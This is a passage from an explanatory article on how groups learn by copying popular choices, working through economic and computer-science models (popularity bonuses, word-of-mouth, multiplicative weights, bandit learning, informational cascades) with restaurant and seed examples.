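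A weaker pull can also do worse than having no popularity information. Maldonado and colleagues give an example with two products, where the better one also looks more appealing before anyone has tried it. With r = 0.5, 83 percent of customers eventually buy what they try, compared with 86 percent without popularity information, because first impressions were the better guide.

A wrong exponent also has its effect much more slowly in these markets than in social sampling, because each new purchase changes the total so little. By the equation in the proof, at r = 0.9 the effect of an early imbalance shrinks by only about a fifth each time the number of purchases grows tenfold. In social sampling, γ = 0.9 reduces the weight of old evidence by a tenth every night.

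The urn results also show that eventual success does not require exact linearity. Gottfried and Grosskinsky prove that the most attractive product still wins if its pull grows slightly faster than its popularity, for example as popularity times the logarithm of popularity. Chance can determine the winner only if pull grows faster than that.

Something similar holds for conformist copying, which means adopting the majority's choice more often than its share alone would imply. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave it a standard formula in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. If x is the share of people who follow one of two customs, the share in the next generation is

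x + Dx(1 − x)(2x − 1)

where D, between 0 and 1, is the strength of conformity. Near an even split this is almost the same as an exponent of 1 + D/2. With D = 0.2, a majority of 60 percent grows to 61 percent, just as it does with γ = 1.1.

The conformist formula and the power rule differ when one side is very small. Under the conformist formula with D = 0.2, a small minority loses a fifth of its share each time, however small it gets. Under the power rule with γ = 1.1, a minority of one in a thousand loses half its share, and a minority of one in a million loses three quarters. Unlike the conformist formula, the power rule can therefore overwhelm any signal once the minority is small enough.

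Suppose diners draw a restaurant by Boyd and Richerson's formula and then apply the usual acceptance test. When the better restaurant has only a few customers, the evidence multiplies its share by about 1.18 on a typical night, and conformity multiplies it by 1 − D, so the restaurant recovers if D is below about 0.16. In a very large town, mild conformists distort the posterior but still reach the right restaurant eventually, whereas people whose exponent on popularity is even slightly above 1 may not.

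### When the best option changes

All this assumes that the best option stays the best. If a chef leaves or a trader gets worse, old evidence should count for less. After 100 nights of linear copying, A's average lead over B is about 17 on the log scale. If A's chef moves to B that night, the lead shrinks by 0.17 a night, and it takes about another 100 nights before B has more diners. With γ = 0.9, it takes about seven nights. A group that gives less weight to old evidence makes more mistakes while nothing changes, but it recovers from a change much faster.

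An exponent below 1 is only a rough way to get this benefit, though. Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, work out what Bayes' rule requires when two options trade places with probability ε (epsilon) after each period. If the posterior for A is q, the prior for the next period is

(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)

If things change one night in twenty (ε = 0.05), a posterior of 0.60 becomes a prior of 0.59, and one of 0.99 becomes 0.94. An exponent of 0.9 also turns 0.60 into 0.59, but it turns 0.99 into 0.98, which is far too high for that rate of change.

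A group of social samplers could follow the exact formula without an exponent. On one try in ten, people would pick either restaurant at random, and on the other nine they would draw in proportion to popularity, as before. Even if A had the largest share this rule allows, three nights in a row favouring B would give B the majority. The smoothing term in the 2016 simulations works the same way, but it suits a world where changes are extremely rare. With γ = 1 and 5,000 followers in total, it is equivalent to picking at random about once in 5,000 tries.

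Bayes' rule still requires linear weighting when the group allows for change, at least if everyone sees the same signals. But the group must know roughly how often things change, and the linear rule without random picks is a poor choice if they change often.

Moscarini and colleagues focused mainly on the harder case where people see earlier choices but not the signals behind them. In their model, an informational cascade would never end if the world were fixed, but every cascade is temporary when the world changes. The old information gradually becomes less relevant until people have reason to use their own signals again.

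If private signals are right 70 percent of the time and the options switch places with probability 0.05, a cascade can last for at most five people. If that probability is 0.01, the limit is 26 people. A cascade on a single option can start only if the probability of a switch is below α(1 − α), where α is the accuracy of the signals. In this example, that threshold is 0.21.

Even when cascades are not permanent, people's actions may not follow changes in the best action closely. *The Emergence of Fads in a Changing World* (2022) uses the same kind of model and finds that, in the long run, people switch between actions more often than the best action changes. Everyone in the model is rational, but noisy signals lead them to switch needlessly.

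The model in *Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (Lévy, Pęski and Vieille, 2024) is closer to social sampling. In each period, a very large population of newcomers arrives. Each newcomer looks up a few choices from the previous period, drawn in proportion to popularity, and can then get a private signal, possibly at a cost, about which of two options is now better.

Suppose newcomers look up two choices, copy them if they agree, and use a signal only if they conflict. Nearly everyone is at A when B becomes the better restaurant. If B's share is a tiny x, the chance of finding one B among two choices is about 2x, and a signal that is right 70 percent of the time then leads to B with probability 0.7. B's share therefore grows by a factor of 1.4 each period. While A was better, the signal led to B with probability 0.3, so B's share was multiplied by 0.6 each period. One period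 of each leaves B with 84 percent of its original share, so minorities shrink faster than they recover. Sooner or later the population gets stuck at one option and no longer responds to changes. Social samplers who share their signals don't have this problem, because a signal against B multiplies its odds by 3/7 and a signal in its favour multiplies them by 7/3, so the two cancel.

A population can't stay stuck, since its choices would not indicate which option is better and people would do well to use their signals again. Lévy and colleagues show that in equilibrium even newcomers who find two matching choices must sometimes rely on their own signals. As a result, if signals are free and right 70 percent of the time, people choose correctly only 70 percent of the time on average, the same as if they could not see one another's choices. This holds however rarely the best option changes, as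 long as it can change. If it never changes, looking up two choices is enough for the whole population to end up choosing the best option.

When people look up more choices and changes are rare, nearly everyone chooses the same option most of the time. After a change, the old consensus persists at first because few newcomers see a dissenter. Once there are enough dissenters, the population moves quickly to the other option. A planner could make the initial delay negligible by having a few people use their signals even when all the choices they have looked up agree. People left to themselves do this too rarely, for the same reason as the diners in Banerjee's example. However, if signals cost nothing and some are strong enough to overturn any belief short of certainty, the consensus is almost always right when changes are rare.

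One result goes against giving popularity a positive weight at all. Suppose signals are very accurate and a newcomer looks up three choices, two of A and one of B. Lévy and colleagues find that B is then more likely to be the better option. A minority that chooses the worse option disappears quickly, while one that chooses the better option takes longer to grow, so a minority large enough to be noticed is probably growing. No positive exponent could lead to this conclusion, because any of them would make the newcomer more likely to consider A.

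## A different linear rule: adding a popularity bonus to observed payoffs

Social samplers multiply an option's popularity by a number that depends on its latest signal. People could instead add the two, treating popularity as extra payoff. Ellison and Fudenberg (1993) study such a rule in *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning*.

In their model, people choose between two technologies, f and g, which could be two varieties of seed. Each season, g's payoff minus f's is θ + ε. Here θ (theta) is the average difference between them, and ε is luck, such as the weather, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −σ and σ (sigma). Everyone who plants the same seed gets the same payoff that season. A fixed fraction of farmers then reconsider their choice, and the rest stay as they are. Those who reconsider see the latest payoffs and the popularity of each seed, but no older records. They choose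 g if

payoff of g − payoff of f ≥ m(1 − 2x)

where x is the share of farmers using g, so 1 − 2x is f's lead in popularity. The number m is the popularity bonus. If m is 1 and 30 percent of farmers use g, they choose g only if it earned at least 0.4 more than f. If 70 percent use it, they choose it even if it earned up to 0.4 less.

If σ = 1 and θ = 0.2, g is the better seed and earns more than f in 60 percent of seasons. Without a bonus, everyone who reconsiders chooses the seed that earned more in the latest season, and g's share fluctuates around 60 percent forever. This share is a rough record of past seasons, because it rises when g earns more and falls when f does. Farmers who take popularity into account therefore use evidence from earlier seasons that none of them has kept.

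### Two meanings of "linear"

In social sampling, "linear" means that the chance of considering an option is proportional to its popularity, whereas in Ellison and Fudenberg's rule the bonus is proportional to the gap in popularity. Their farmers' choices also involve no randomness, so all those who reconsider in the same season see the same figures and make the same choice. A huge win for g leads no more of them to choose g than a win that just meets the requirement. The shares therefore don't match a posterior probability, and the group can reach the right answer without being collectively rational in the sense used so far.

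The two rules are closer than they look, however. Averaged over the season's luck, the chance that farmers who reconsider choose g is

1/2 + [θ − m(1 − 2x)] / 2σ

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. When m = σ, this simplifies to x + θ/2σ, which in the example is x + 0.1. If the seeds were equally good, the chance would be exactly x, the same as if the farmers had together copied one random person. Popularity then has no tendency to grow or shrink by itself, so even a slight difference in quality pushes it in the right direction on average.

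A bonus above σ makes the chance rise faster than popularity, as an exponent above 1 does near an even split. *Economists' Models of Learning* (Sobel, 2000) describes an older model by Smallwood and Conlisk with the same dividing line. Consumers in that model change brands only after their brand fails, and never compare payoffs. If they pick brands in proportion to market share, only the best brands survive. If they favour popular brands more strongly, a bad brand that starts out popular can take the whole market. If they favour them less, brands of different quality coexist.

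### The points of no return

Luck is never better than σ or worse than −σ, so g's lead in payoff always lies between θ − σ and θ + σ. If g is so unpopular that farmers require a lead of more than θ + σ, no season can ever persuade them to plant it. This happens when x is below

1/2 − (σ + θ) / 2m

At or below this level, g's share can only fall. If g is popular enough, the reverse is true, and even its worst season will not put anyone off. Its share can only rise when x is at least

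1/2 + (σ − θ) / 2m

Some values of m put one or both of these thresholds outside the range from 0 to 1, where popularity can never reach them.

| m | g can only fall from | g can only rise from | Result when σ = 1 and θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no level | no level | g's share fluctuates around 70% |
| 1 | no level | 90% and above | g takes over from any start |
| 1.5 | 10% and below | about 77% and above | either seed can take over |

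With m = 1, farmers have a 10 percent chance of choosing g even when nobody is using it, provided they can still see what it would have earned. Eventually, a run of good seasons takes g past 90 percent, after which it can't lose. With m = 1.5, g dies out if it starts at or below 10 percent. If the seeds start equally popular and half the farmers reconsider each season, g wins only about two times in three. With m = 0.5, the chance of choosing g is 0.35 + 0.5x, which equals x when x is 70 percent, and no level of popularity protects g from a bad season.

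Ellison and Fudenberg prove the general result in Proposition 2. If m = σ, the better technology always takes over, however small its advantage. If m is larger, the population can settle permanently on the worse technology, and if m is smaller, the technologies' popularity can keep fluctuating.

The thresholds imply that the better seed is sure to win if m differs from σ by less than θ. In the example, m can be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2. If θ were only 0.02, m would have to be between 0.98 and 1.02, but a group that ended up with a seed 0.02 worse would lose very little.

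Too much weight on popularity can also mislead people who reason well. In *Learning from Viral Information* (2022), rational users of a social media platform see a sample of signals and pass on those they think are more likely to be true. Giving more weight to popular signals can help users combine their information, but it can also produce a stable state in which false signals circulate widely because users keep seeing them and passing them on.

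### The price of accuracy is speed

The bonus that guarantees the right result also slows the adoption of a new technology, because nobody is using it yet. Suppose g is new and 10 percent of farmers reconsider each season. With m = 1, g's share rises by an average of one percentage point a season, so it takes about 90 seasons to reach 90 percent. Farmers who ignore popularity adopt g much faster at first. After 20 seasons, an average of 53 percent of them use it, compared with at most 20 percent under the bonus. They stay ahead on average for about the first 60 seasons. After that they do worse, because about 40 percent of them use the wrong seed in any season, and their regret stays at 0.08 a season.

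The delay is longer when the seeds are more alike. If θ is 0.02, the average gain is a tenth of a percentage point a season, and g needs nearly 1,000 seasons to become safe. Farmers with one harvest a year would wait nearly 1,000 years, so it hardly matters to them that the better seed is certain to win eventually.

Markets where people learn from reviews have a similar trade-off, though for a different reason. *Balanced Social Learning* (2026) finds that when people choose among several products, they get close to the best long-run outcome only if society learns from reviews slowly and in a particular way. Slow learning lets beliefs about the good products rise together, so people keep trying all of them, even though each person buys what looks best at the time. With a single product, faster learning is always better. Farmers in the 1993 model don't need this exploration because they see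 the results of both seeds every season.

### Would people choose this bonus?

The working-paper version, *Rules of thumb for social learning* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 1992), includes a game in which people choose their own popularity weights. Ellison and Fudenberg find that m = σ is an equilibrium, so if everyone else uses that weight, nobody gains by using a different one.

This is easiest to see for farmers who care about their long-run average payoff. Once nearly everyone has settled on g, a farmer with m = 1 stays with it whatever the weather, while one with m = 0.5 would leave it about 15 percent of the time, after its worst seasons. A farmer with a larger bonus would do no better than the others, since they are all already using the best seed. Social samplers, by contrast, are always tempted to pick the leader. The bonus rule avoids this conflict in the long run, although farmers who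 ignored popularity would still do better in the first seasons after a good new seed appears.

The right m depends on how much payoffs vary, which farmers can learn only by watching payoffs for many seasons. But the rule is meant for people who ignore past payoffs, so it is unclear how they would know the right m. Ellison and Fudenberg acknowledge that they chose the linear form for convenience, and Sobel complains more broadly that such models explain little about where their rules come from.

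The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. Ellison and Fudenberg point out that their rule works against a technology with a better mean but a worse median. Suppose g earns 1 less than f in 60 percent of seasons and 3 more in the other 40 percent, so it earns 0.6 more on average. If the popularity bonus m is below 1, farmers who reconsider will choose g only 40 percent of the time, however popular it is, because they respond to which technology earned more and hardly at all to how much more. A bonus between 1 and 3 would let g take over, but a farmer would need to know about g's less frequent, larger gains to choose a bonus of that size.

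Sobel suggests that a population might also learn well if some people followed market share and others followed payoffs. That depends on how the first group uses popularity. If each of them copies a random farmer while the rest choose the latest winner, g's share will average 60 percent, as it does without a bonus. The copying makes the share steadier but no more accurate. In the 1993 model, learning improves because each person weighs popularity against payoffs.

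### Hearing from only a few people

People can give weight to popularity without knowing what is popular. In *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning* (1995), Ellison and Fudenberg consider people who hear about the latest choices and payoffs of a random sample of others. People who hear only about the option they already use stay with it. Otherwise, they choose the option with the higher average payoff, counting their own payoff along with those they hear about. As Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise the result, everyone ends up with the better option if each person hears from few others, but the population never settles on it if each person hears from many.

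To see why, suppose again that seed g wins in 60 percent of seasons and that 10 percent of farmers reconsider each season, but that each of them now hears from just one other farmer. A tiny minority still uses seed f, and everyone else uses g. When g wins, the f users who reconsider switch to g, so f's share shrinks by a tenth. When f wins, they stay with f, and the few g users who hear from one of them switch to f, so its share grows by a tenth. In ten typical seasons, f's share is multiplied by 0.9 six times and by 1.1 four times, which leaves it 22 percent smaller, so f eventually disappears.

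If each farmer hears from two others, a g user is twice as likely to hear about f, so f's share grows by a fifth when it wins. Over ten typical seasons, f's tiny share now grows by about 10 percent, and f never disappears. With very large samples, everyone who reconsiders knows about both seeds and chooses the latest winner, as if there were no popularity bonus.

Small samples therefore have the same effect as a bonus, because people seldom hear about a rare option and can't switch to something they haven't heard of. A sample can be so small that it acts like an excessive bonus. If half the farmers reconsider each season, a rare seed loses half its share whenever it has a bad season. If each farmer then hears from only one person, a newly introduced g tends to die out even though it is better. Hearing from two or three people lets g take over from any starting point, but four is too many,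 because f survives. The best sample size depends on how quickly people change their minds, which no individual farmer is likely to know.

Wu (2026), in *When Good News Fails in Evolution*, also reads the 1995 model as containing an implicit popularity bias. Wu separates how often people encounter an option from how likely they are to adopt it once they do, and shows that encounters matter relative to an option's current number of users. When people encounter options in proportion to their popularity and adopt them on good news, every option gets the same number of encounters per user, and the better one grows faster. If rare options get many more encounters per user than common ones, as they do in large word-of-mouth samples, even the best option may not hold the whole population.

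The harm from larger samples comes from the rule of thumb, which uses the payoffs in a sample but leaves out how many people in it chose each option. Banerjee and Fudenberg later studied rational people who use both. According to Sobel, they proved that such a population always reaches the efficient outcome if everyone hears from at least two others and the payoff reports are informative enough to change some people's choices.

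### When people need different things

All these results assume that the same option is best for everyone. Ellison and Fudenberg also model farmers spread along a line, for example from dry land to wet, with f better at one end and g at the other. Each farmer learns from neighbours within a certain distance, most of whom need the same seed. In this setting, no popularity weight makes everyone choose correctly.

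The problem arises at the border between the two groups. A farmer just on g's side of it might see 55 percent of neighbours using g. With m = 1, g's bonus is then only 0.1, and if the seeds are nearly equal on that land, f will beat g by more than that in about 45 percent of seasons. A larger m would make these farmers' choices steadier, but it could also fix the border in the wrong place, because farmers who wrongly use f would be surrounded by others doing the same. Hedlund and Oyarzun (2016) note in *Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* that smaller neighbourhoods increase the share of people in this model who end up choosing correctly. But a new seed can then spread only a short distance each season, so reaching this accuracy is likely to take longer.

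Hedlund and Oyarzun study a population that mixes the two kinds of people. Each person meets others at random, sees their choices and payoffs, and gets a rough indication of how much their own payoff from the same option would differ. A farmer in a remote area, for instance, may know that hybrid maize seed costs more to obtain there. When two people who use different options meet, each is somewhat more likely to end up with the one that suits them. If the same option suited everyone, this would be enough for the whole population to find it, because people would see it more often as it became more popular.

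With two types, the same process always leaves some people with the wrong option. Suppose that after meeting someone with the other option, a person of either type ends up with the right one 60 percent of the time. If the types are equally numerous, only 60 percent of each use the right option in the long run. If one type makes up less than 40 percent of the population, its option disappears and all its members use the wrong one. The type with more at stake also has an advantage, because its members are less likely to switch away from the right option.

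Hedlund and Oyarzun find that the more a type meets its own members, the more of them choose correctly, but the fewer members of the other type do. They also apply the model to a monopolist, who earns less than if all consumers were fully informed. The monopolist has to keep the price low enough that people who like the product remain clearly better off with it, or everyone eventually stops buying. At such a price, some people who have no use for the product copy those who like it and buy it too.

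Relying on popularity can hurt people even when they pay attention to their own tastes. In *Social Learning and Selective Attention*, people use popularity only to decide which options to look at, then check how well each one suits them. The set of options that anyone chooses is still too small, because people who try something unfamiliar ignore how others would benefit from learning about it. The model therefore supports policies that encourage early experimentation.

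A careful reader of a popularity count can roughly allow for differences in taste. An option that suits few people must be unusually good to become as popular as one that suits nearly everyone. Tucker and Zhang (2011) tested this idea in a field experiment on a website that listed wedding vendors. After the site began showing vendors' popularity, those with narrow appeal received more visits than equally popular vendors with broad appeal.

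## Exploration, chance and speed in groups of limited size

Most of the results so far describe groups so large that the share choosing each option equals the probability of choosing it. In a smaller group, chance makes popularity only an approximation of the posterior. Suppose social sampling gives each of 100 diners a 0.62 chance of going to restaurant A. The number who go will typically differ from 62 by about five. The next night's diners will use the actual share as their prior, so this error carries over along with the evidence.

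When two restaurants are about equally popular, chance matters little if signals are strong. On the log scale used earlier, a night that favours A over B shifts the odds by 0.85 when η is 0.7, while chance in a group of 100 shifts them by about 0.2. When η is 0.51, such a night shifts the odds by 0.04, and the group would need 2,500 diners for chance shifts to be that small.

Unpopular options are in more danger. If an option has a share of 1/M, the chance that none of N people pick it is

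(1 − 1/M)^N

or roughly e^(−N/M) when M is large. With ten equally popular restaurants, this is 35 percent for a group of ten, 0.5 percent for a group of 50, and about 1 in 38,000 for a group of 100. But a few bad nights can take even the best restaurant well below an equal share. At 1 percent, a group of 100 has a 37 percent chance of losing it in a single night. After that nobody can copy it, however good its signals are.

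### Copying with a few random choices

*A Distributed Learning Dynamics in Social Groups* (Celis, Krafft and Vishnoi, 2017) studies a version of social sampling in which an option that everyone has dropped can return. In each period, a person considers an option picked uniformly at random with a small probability μ, and otherwise considers the last choice of a random member of the group. They adopt the option with probability β if its latest signal is good and 1 − β if it is bad, where β is above one half. Anyone who rejects the option sits out until the next period. The m options can have any qualities, so the model does not need the hide-and-seek assumption. The measure of the group's performance is its regret, not whether the share of people choosing each option matches a posterior.

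If 10,000 people choose among ten restaurants and μ is 0.001, about ten people consider a random restaurant each night. If a restaurant has lost all its customers, someone will usually consider it again within a few nights.

A group needs both copying and evidence to settle reliably on the best option. If people copied one another and ignored the signals, 100 diners split evenly between two restaurants would all end up at the same one by chance, after about 140 nights on average. With ten equally popular restaurants, the best one would end up with all the diners only one time in ten. If people considered restaurants at random and used only the latest signal, evidence would not accumulate from night to night. With β at 0.7, a restaurant that is good on 70 percent of nights would average about 11 percent of the diners against nine rivals that are good on half their nights, however long the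 process ran.

In a very large group, the two steps together carry out a form of the multiplicative weights algorithm, which computer scientists use to combine advice from many experts. One bookkeeper could run it alone:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. In each period, take a fraction μ of the total weight and divide it equally among the options.
3. Multiply an option's weight by β if its signal is good and by 1 − β if it is bad.
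4. Choose an option with probability equal to its share of the total weight, then return to step 2.

Celis and colleagues call their version stochastic because the signals are random, whereas the usual algorithm must work for any sequence of results. The bookkeeper is applying Bayes' rule if μ = 0, β = η and the hide-and-seek assumption holds. The group doesn't need a bookkeeper because each option's popularity records its weight.

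The guarantees depend on δ = ln(β/(1 − β)), the amount by which an option with a good signal gains on one with a bad signal, in logarithms. For β up to about 0.73, Celis and colleagues prove that average regret over T periods in an infinite group is at most

ln(m)/(δT) + δ + 6μ/δ

The first term is the regret from searching for the best option, and it shrinks with time. The second comes from reacting strongly to single signals, and the third from considering options at random. If T is at least ln(m)/δ² and μ is at most δ²/6, no term exceeds δ, so regret is at most 3δ. For a large enough finite group, the bound is 6δ.

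The proof compares the best option's weight with the total weight. Step 3 reduces every weight, but by less after a good signal, so the best option's weight shrinks slowly if its signals are often good. The total shrinks slowly only when options that already have a lot of weight do well, which is when many people get good results. Because the total can't be smaller than the best option's weight, the group's results can't fall far behind the best option's.

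### How large is large enough?

For ten options, the guarantees come to this:

| β | δ | Periods needed | Bound for an infinite group | Bound for a finite group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 57 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 1,439 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Regret can never exceed 1, so the finite bound is useless at β = 0.55. At β = 0.51 it is informative, but it takes 1,439 periods, or almost four years of dinners. Even in an infinite group, the best option's average share is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 3δ/(η₁ − η₂), where η₁ and η₂ are the qualities of the two best options. At β = 0.51, this lower bound is 40 percent if the qualities differ by 0.2, but zero or negative if they differ by 0.12 or less.

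The required group size is a much bigger problem. Celis and colleagues summarize it as roughly m^(1/δ²), which for ten options and β = 0.51 is about 10^625 people, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The formal theorem is stricter. Its printed condition seems to contain a misprint, because no group could satisfy it. With the correction the proof suggests and the largest μ the theorem allows, the group needs about 10^11,000 people.

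These numbers are so large because the proof allows the gap between the finite and the infinite group to grow fivefold in every period. For 10,000 people, the comparison is no longer useful after two periods. The proof covers longer stretches of time by dividing them into blocks and starting a new comparison for each one. It can do this because random choices keep every option above some minimum share. But in this example each block lasts nearly 8,000 periods, so the group has to be large enough to keep the gap small after that many fivefold increases.

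This limit comes from the proof and may not apply to real groups, in which many chance errors cancel. The regret bounds are also loose. Suppose the best of ten restaurants is good on 70 percent of nights and the others on 50 percent, β is 0.55, and μ is 0.0067, the largest value the theorem allows. A direct calculation for a very large group gives long-run regret below 0.04, while the theorem guarantees only that it is at most 0.60.

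A value of β close to one half improves the guarantee but slows the group down. With the same restaurants and hardly any random choices, the best one typically needs about 27 nights to get 100 times as many diners as a given rival if β is 0.7, about 115 if β is 0.55, and about 575 if β is 0.51. Krafft and colleagues found that the users of eToro seem to have erred on the slow side.

However, small groups have a reason to be slow, because a run of bad luck can leave nobody choosing the better option. Suppose 10 of 100 diners are at the better of two restaurants, which then has three bad nights while the other has three good ones. If β is 0.7, the better restaurant's expected share falls to 0.9 percent, and the chance that nobody chooses it on a given night is then about 42 percent. If β is 0.55, its expected share falls only to 5.7 percent, and that chance is 0.3 percent.

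### Does the group explore?

A person choosing repeatedly among slot machines learns about a machine only by playing it. Playing the one that has paid best so far earns more now, but trying another might reveal a better one. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem. The conflict between trying other machines and playing the best one so far is the exploration-exploitation dilemma.

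Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is one of the best-known solutions. The player chooses each machine with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, given the results so far. To do this, the player can draw a possible payout rate for each machine from the posterior and play the machine with the highest rate. A machine that the player has hardly tried might still be the best, so it keeps getting some plays. As results come in, the posterior narrows and the player gradually stops trying the worse machines. The method's regret is close to the lowest any method can achieve.

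In an infinite group facing the hide-and-seek problem, a social sampler also chooses each option with the posterior probability that it is best. Krafft and colleagues conclude that social sampling reproduces Thompson sampling, and that a group can therefore come close to solving the exploration problem.

The conclusion does not follow from the matching probabilities, because their model contains no exploration problem. The group receives signals about every restaurant no matter where people eat, so it learns nothing extra from the people whom Thompson sampling sends away from the current leader. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that their own model has the same feature, and describe the population as solving a "full-information version of the problem."

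Testing the claim properly requires a model in which the evidence depends on what people choose. In such a model, spreading people across the options would help, because a group that kept a tenth of its members at C would continue to learn about C.

### When only chosen options give evidence

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models people who arrive one at a time, see every earlier choice and result, and choose between two options without considering what later arrivals could learn. If they pick the option with the higher average so far, they can easily get stuck on the worse one. Suppose A is good 70 percent of the time and B 50 percent, and the group starts with one result from each. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, A's result is bad and B's is good. A's average is then zero and B's always stays above zero, so nobody tries A again. Starting with more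 results makes this failure less likely but still possible.

The group in this model fails because no one produces the missing evidence, not because anyone hides information. Pessimists get stuck just as easily, but a small minority of optimists helps a great deal. Optimists judge each option by the top of its plausible range, which is high for an option with few results, so they try it again.

People who choose several times have some reason to explore for their own benefit, but not always enough for the group to settle on the better option. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) model people who each make a fixed number of choices, with a small penalty for each try. If each option always gave the same reward, and people made two choices and cared only about the better result, the first person would try both options and everyone would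 learn which was better. When results are noisy, the group can still abandon the better option for good, and average regret does not fall to zero.

Some copying rules do much better, because their users don't all move to the current leader at once. In *Simple Opinion Dynamics for No-Regret Learning* (Lazarsfeld and Alistarh, 2023), each person sees the result of their own choice, then learns the choice and result of a random other person. They switch to that person's option with a probability proportional to its result. Suppose 20 percent of diners are at A and the rest are at B, tonight A is good and B is bad, and the chance of switching after hearing of a good dinner is one quarter. A quarter of the B diners who meet an A diner switch, so A's share rises to about 24 percent.

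Everyone who chooses the same option in a round gets the same result, so one customer per option is enough for the group as a whole to see a signal from every option, although each member sees no more than two. The spread of choices therefore produces evidence in this setting. Lazarsfeld and Alistarh prove that if the group is large and has few options, its total regret stops growing, and everyone very probably settles on the best option within about 2√n ln(n) rounds, where n is the number of people. For 10,000 people, that is about 1,800 rounds. They also note that the regret bounds of Celis and colleagues can approach zero only if the group's size grows exponentially with the number of periods.

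This success depends on the quality of the options staying the same. If quality can change in any way, the guarantee for a million people covers only about four rounds. Over periods longer than roughly √n rounds, some sequences of results cause the group heavy losses throughout. An option may have no customers left to recommend it by the time it becomes the best.

Results can also differ between people who choose the same option. Su, Zubeldia and Lynch (2018), in *Collaboratively Learning the Best Option on Graphs, Using Bounded Local Memory*, model people who remember only their current favourite. From time to time each person asks a random contact for a recommendation, tries it, and adopts it if the result is good. If the best restaurant serves a good meal with probability p₁ and the next best with probability p₂, each change in the number of people who favour the best is at least p₁/p₂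 times as likely to be a gain as a loss. If everyone has the same number of contacts and the network is connected, the chance that the whole group ends up with the best option is at least

1 − (p₂/p₁)^k

where k is the number of people who favour it at the start. With meal probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, ten initial supporters give at least a 96 percent chance of success, and 20 give 99.9 percent. With 0.60 and 0.58, about 90 supporters are necessary for 95 percent, but a mistake then costs very little. Groups of quite ordinary size can therefore learn reliably by copying, even when they get evidence only from what they try.

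Even a large group may learn slowly. If the probability of a good meal is 0.7 at the best restaurant and 0.5 at the others, the best restaurant's share of diners can take up to about 22 decisions per person to grow from 10 to 90 percent. If 1,000 diners started out evenly spread over ten restaurants and pooled their results, they could almost certainly identify the best one after the first night.

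When nobody favours the best option at the start, it can spread only if someone tries it without a recommendation. In the model of Su and colleagues, people who don't have a favourite yet sometimes try a random option. These random tries stop once everyone has a favourite, so the group can reach full agreement. In the model of Celis and colleagues, the random tries never stop, so some people are always at worse options, but the group can respond if one of those options improves.

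A similar process helps honeybees choose a nest site. Scouts visit possible sites, then return to the swarm and dance, for longer if the site seemed better. Other scouts visit the site advertised by the first dance they come across. Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, simulated a simplified version with ten sites and noisy estimates of quality. Swarms with 500 scouts settled on the best site, but much smaller swarms often settled on a worse one. Real swarms of about 10,000 bees use roughly 200 to 500 scouts, but the similarity to the simulation is suggestive at most, because Soma and colleagues describe their settings as largely arbitrary. Real scouts also sometimes commit to a site without seeing a dance for it, which can bring back sites that copying alone would lose.

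Copying can encourage exploration when people would otherwise explore too little. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and colleagues (2022) simulated people who see everyone's choices but only their own payoffs. A safe option always pays 1, and a risky one pays 1.5 on average. Someone who has bad luck with the risky option tends to avoid it and so never finds out that it is better.

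Suppose such a person would choose the risky option only 5 percent of the time alone, but gives popularity a quarter of the weight in each choice. If 30 percent of the group choose the risky option and the popularity exponent is 1, the person's chance of trying it rises to 11 percent. If the exponent is 4, the chance falls slightly, to 4.6 percent, because the minority has very little influence. In the simulations, which mostly used groups of ten, linear copying (an exponent of 1) helped people return to the risky option in a wide range of conditions. An exponent of 4 also helped in many cases, but when people relied heavily on popularity, they sometimes chose the better option less often than if they had learned alone.

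## Informational cascades: how sensible copying stops the flow of evidence

In social sampling, everyone can see the latest evidence, and popularity only has to convey the older evidence. Economists have mostly studied a harder case, in which each person has one private signal and sees what other people chose but not why. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that people in this position soon stop learning from one another, even if they all reason perfectly.

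### The first few diners

Suppose restaurants A and B are equally likely to be the better one. Diners arrive one at a time in a fixed order, and each chooses once. Each has a private signal that points to the better restaurant with probability p = 0.7, independently of everyone else's signal. Each also sees all the earlier choices and picks the restaurant that is more likely to be better, tossing a coin if the two are equally likely.

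The first diner has only a signal and follows it, say to A. The second diner can infer the first diner's signal from this choice. If the second diner's own signal also favours A, the second diner goes to A. If it favours B, the two signals cancel and the second diner tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two diners both went to A. The third knows that the first had a signal for A, and that the second either had one too or had a signal for B and chose A by tossing a coin. If A is better, the chance of both choosing A is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2), or 0.595. If B is better, it is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2), or 0.195. The odds that A is better are therefore about 3.05 to 1. A private signal for B multiplies these odds by 3/7, reducing them to about 1.31 to 1. The third diner therefore goes to A even with a signal for B, and has a 57 percent chance of being right.

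The fourth diner can work out that the third would have chosen A with either signal. The third's choice therefore adds no evidence, and the fourth diner and everyone behind face the same odds of 3.05 to 1. The public belief in A, which is what an observer would think after seeing the choices but no private signal, stays at 75 percent however many people join.

If the first two diners choose differently, their signals must have differed. The two signals cancel out, leaving the third diner in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one restaurant is two choices ahead. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) treats a similar process as a random walk, in which the lead goes up or down by one with each choice until people stop using their signals. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) expresses the stopping point in log odds. People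 use their private signals only while the public log odds are smaller than the weight of one signal, ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. After two choices of A, the public log odds reach 1.12 and stop changing.

### How often the line goes wrong

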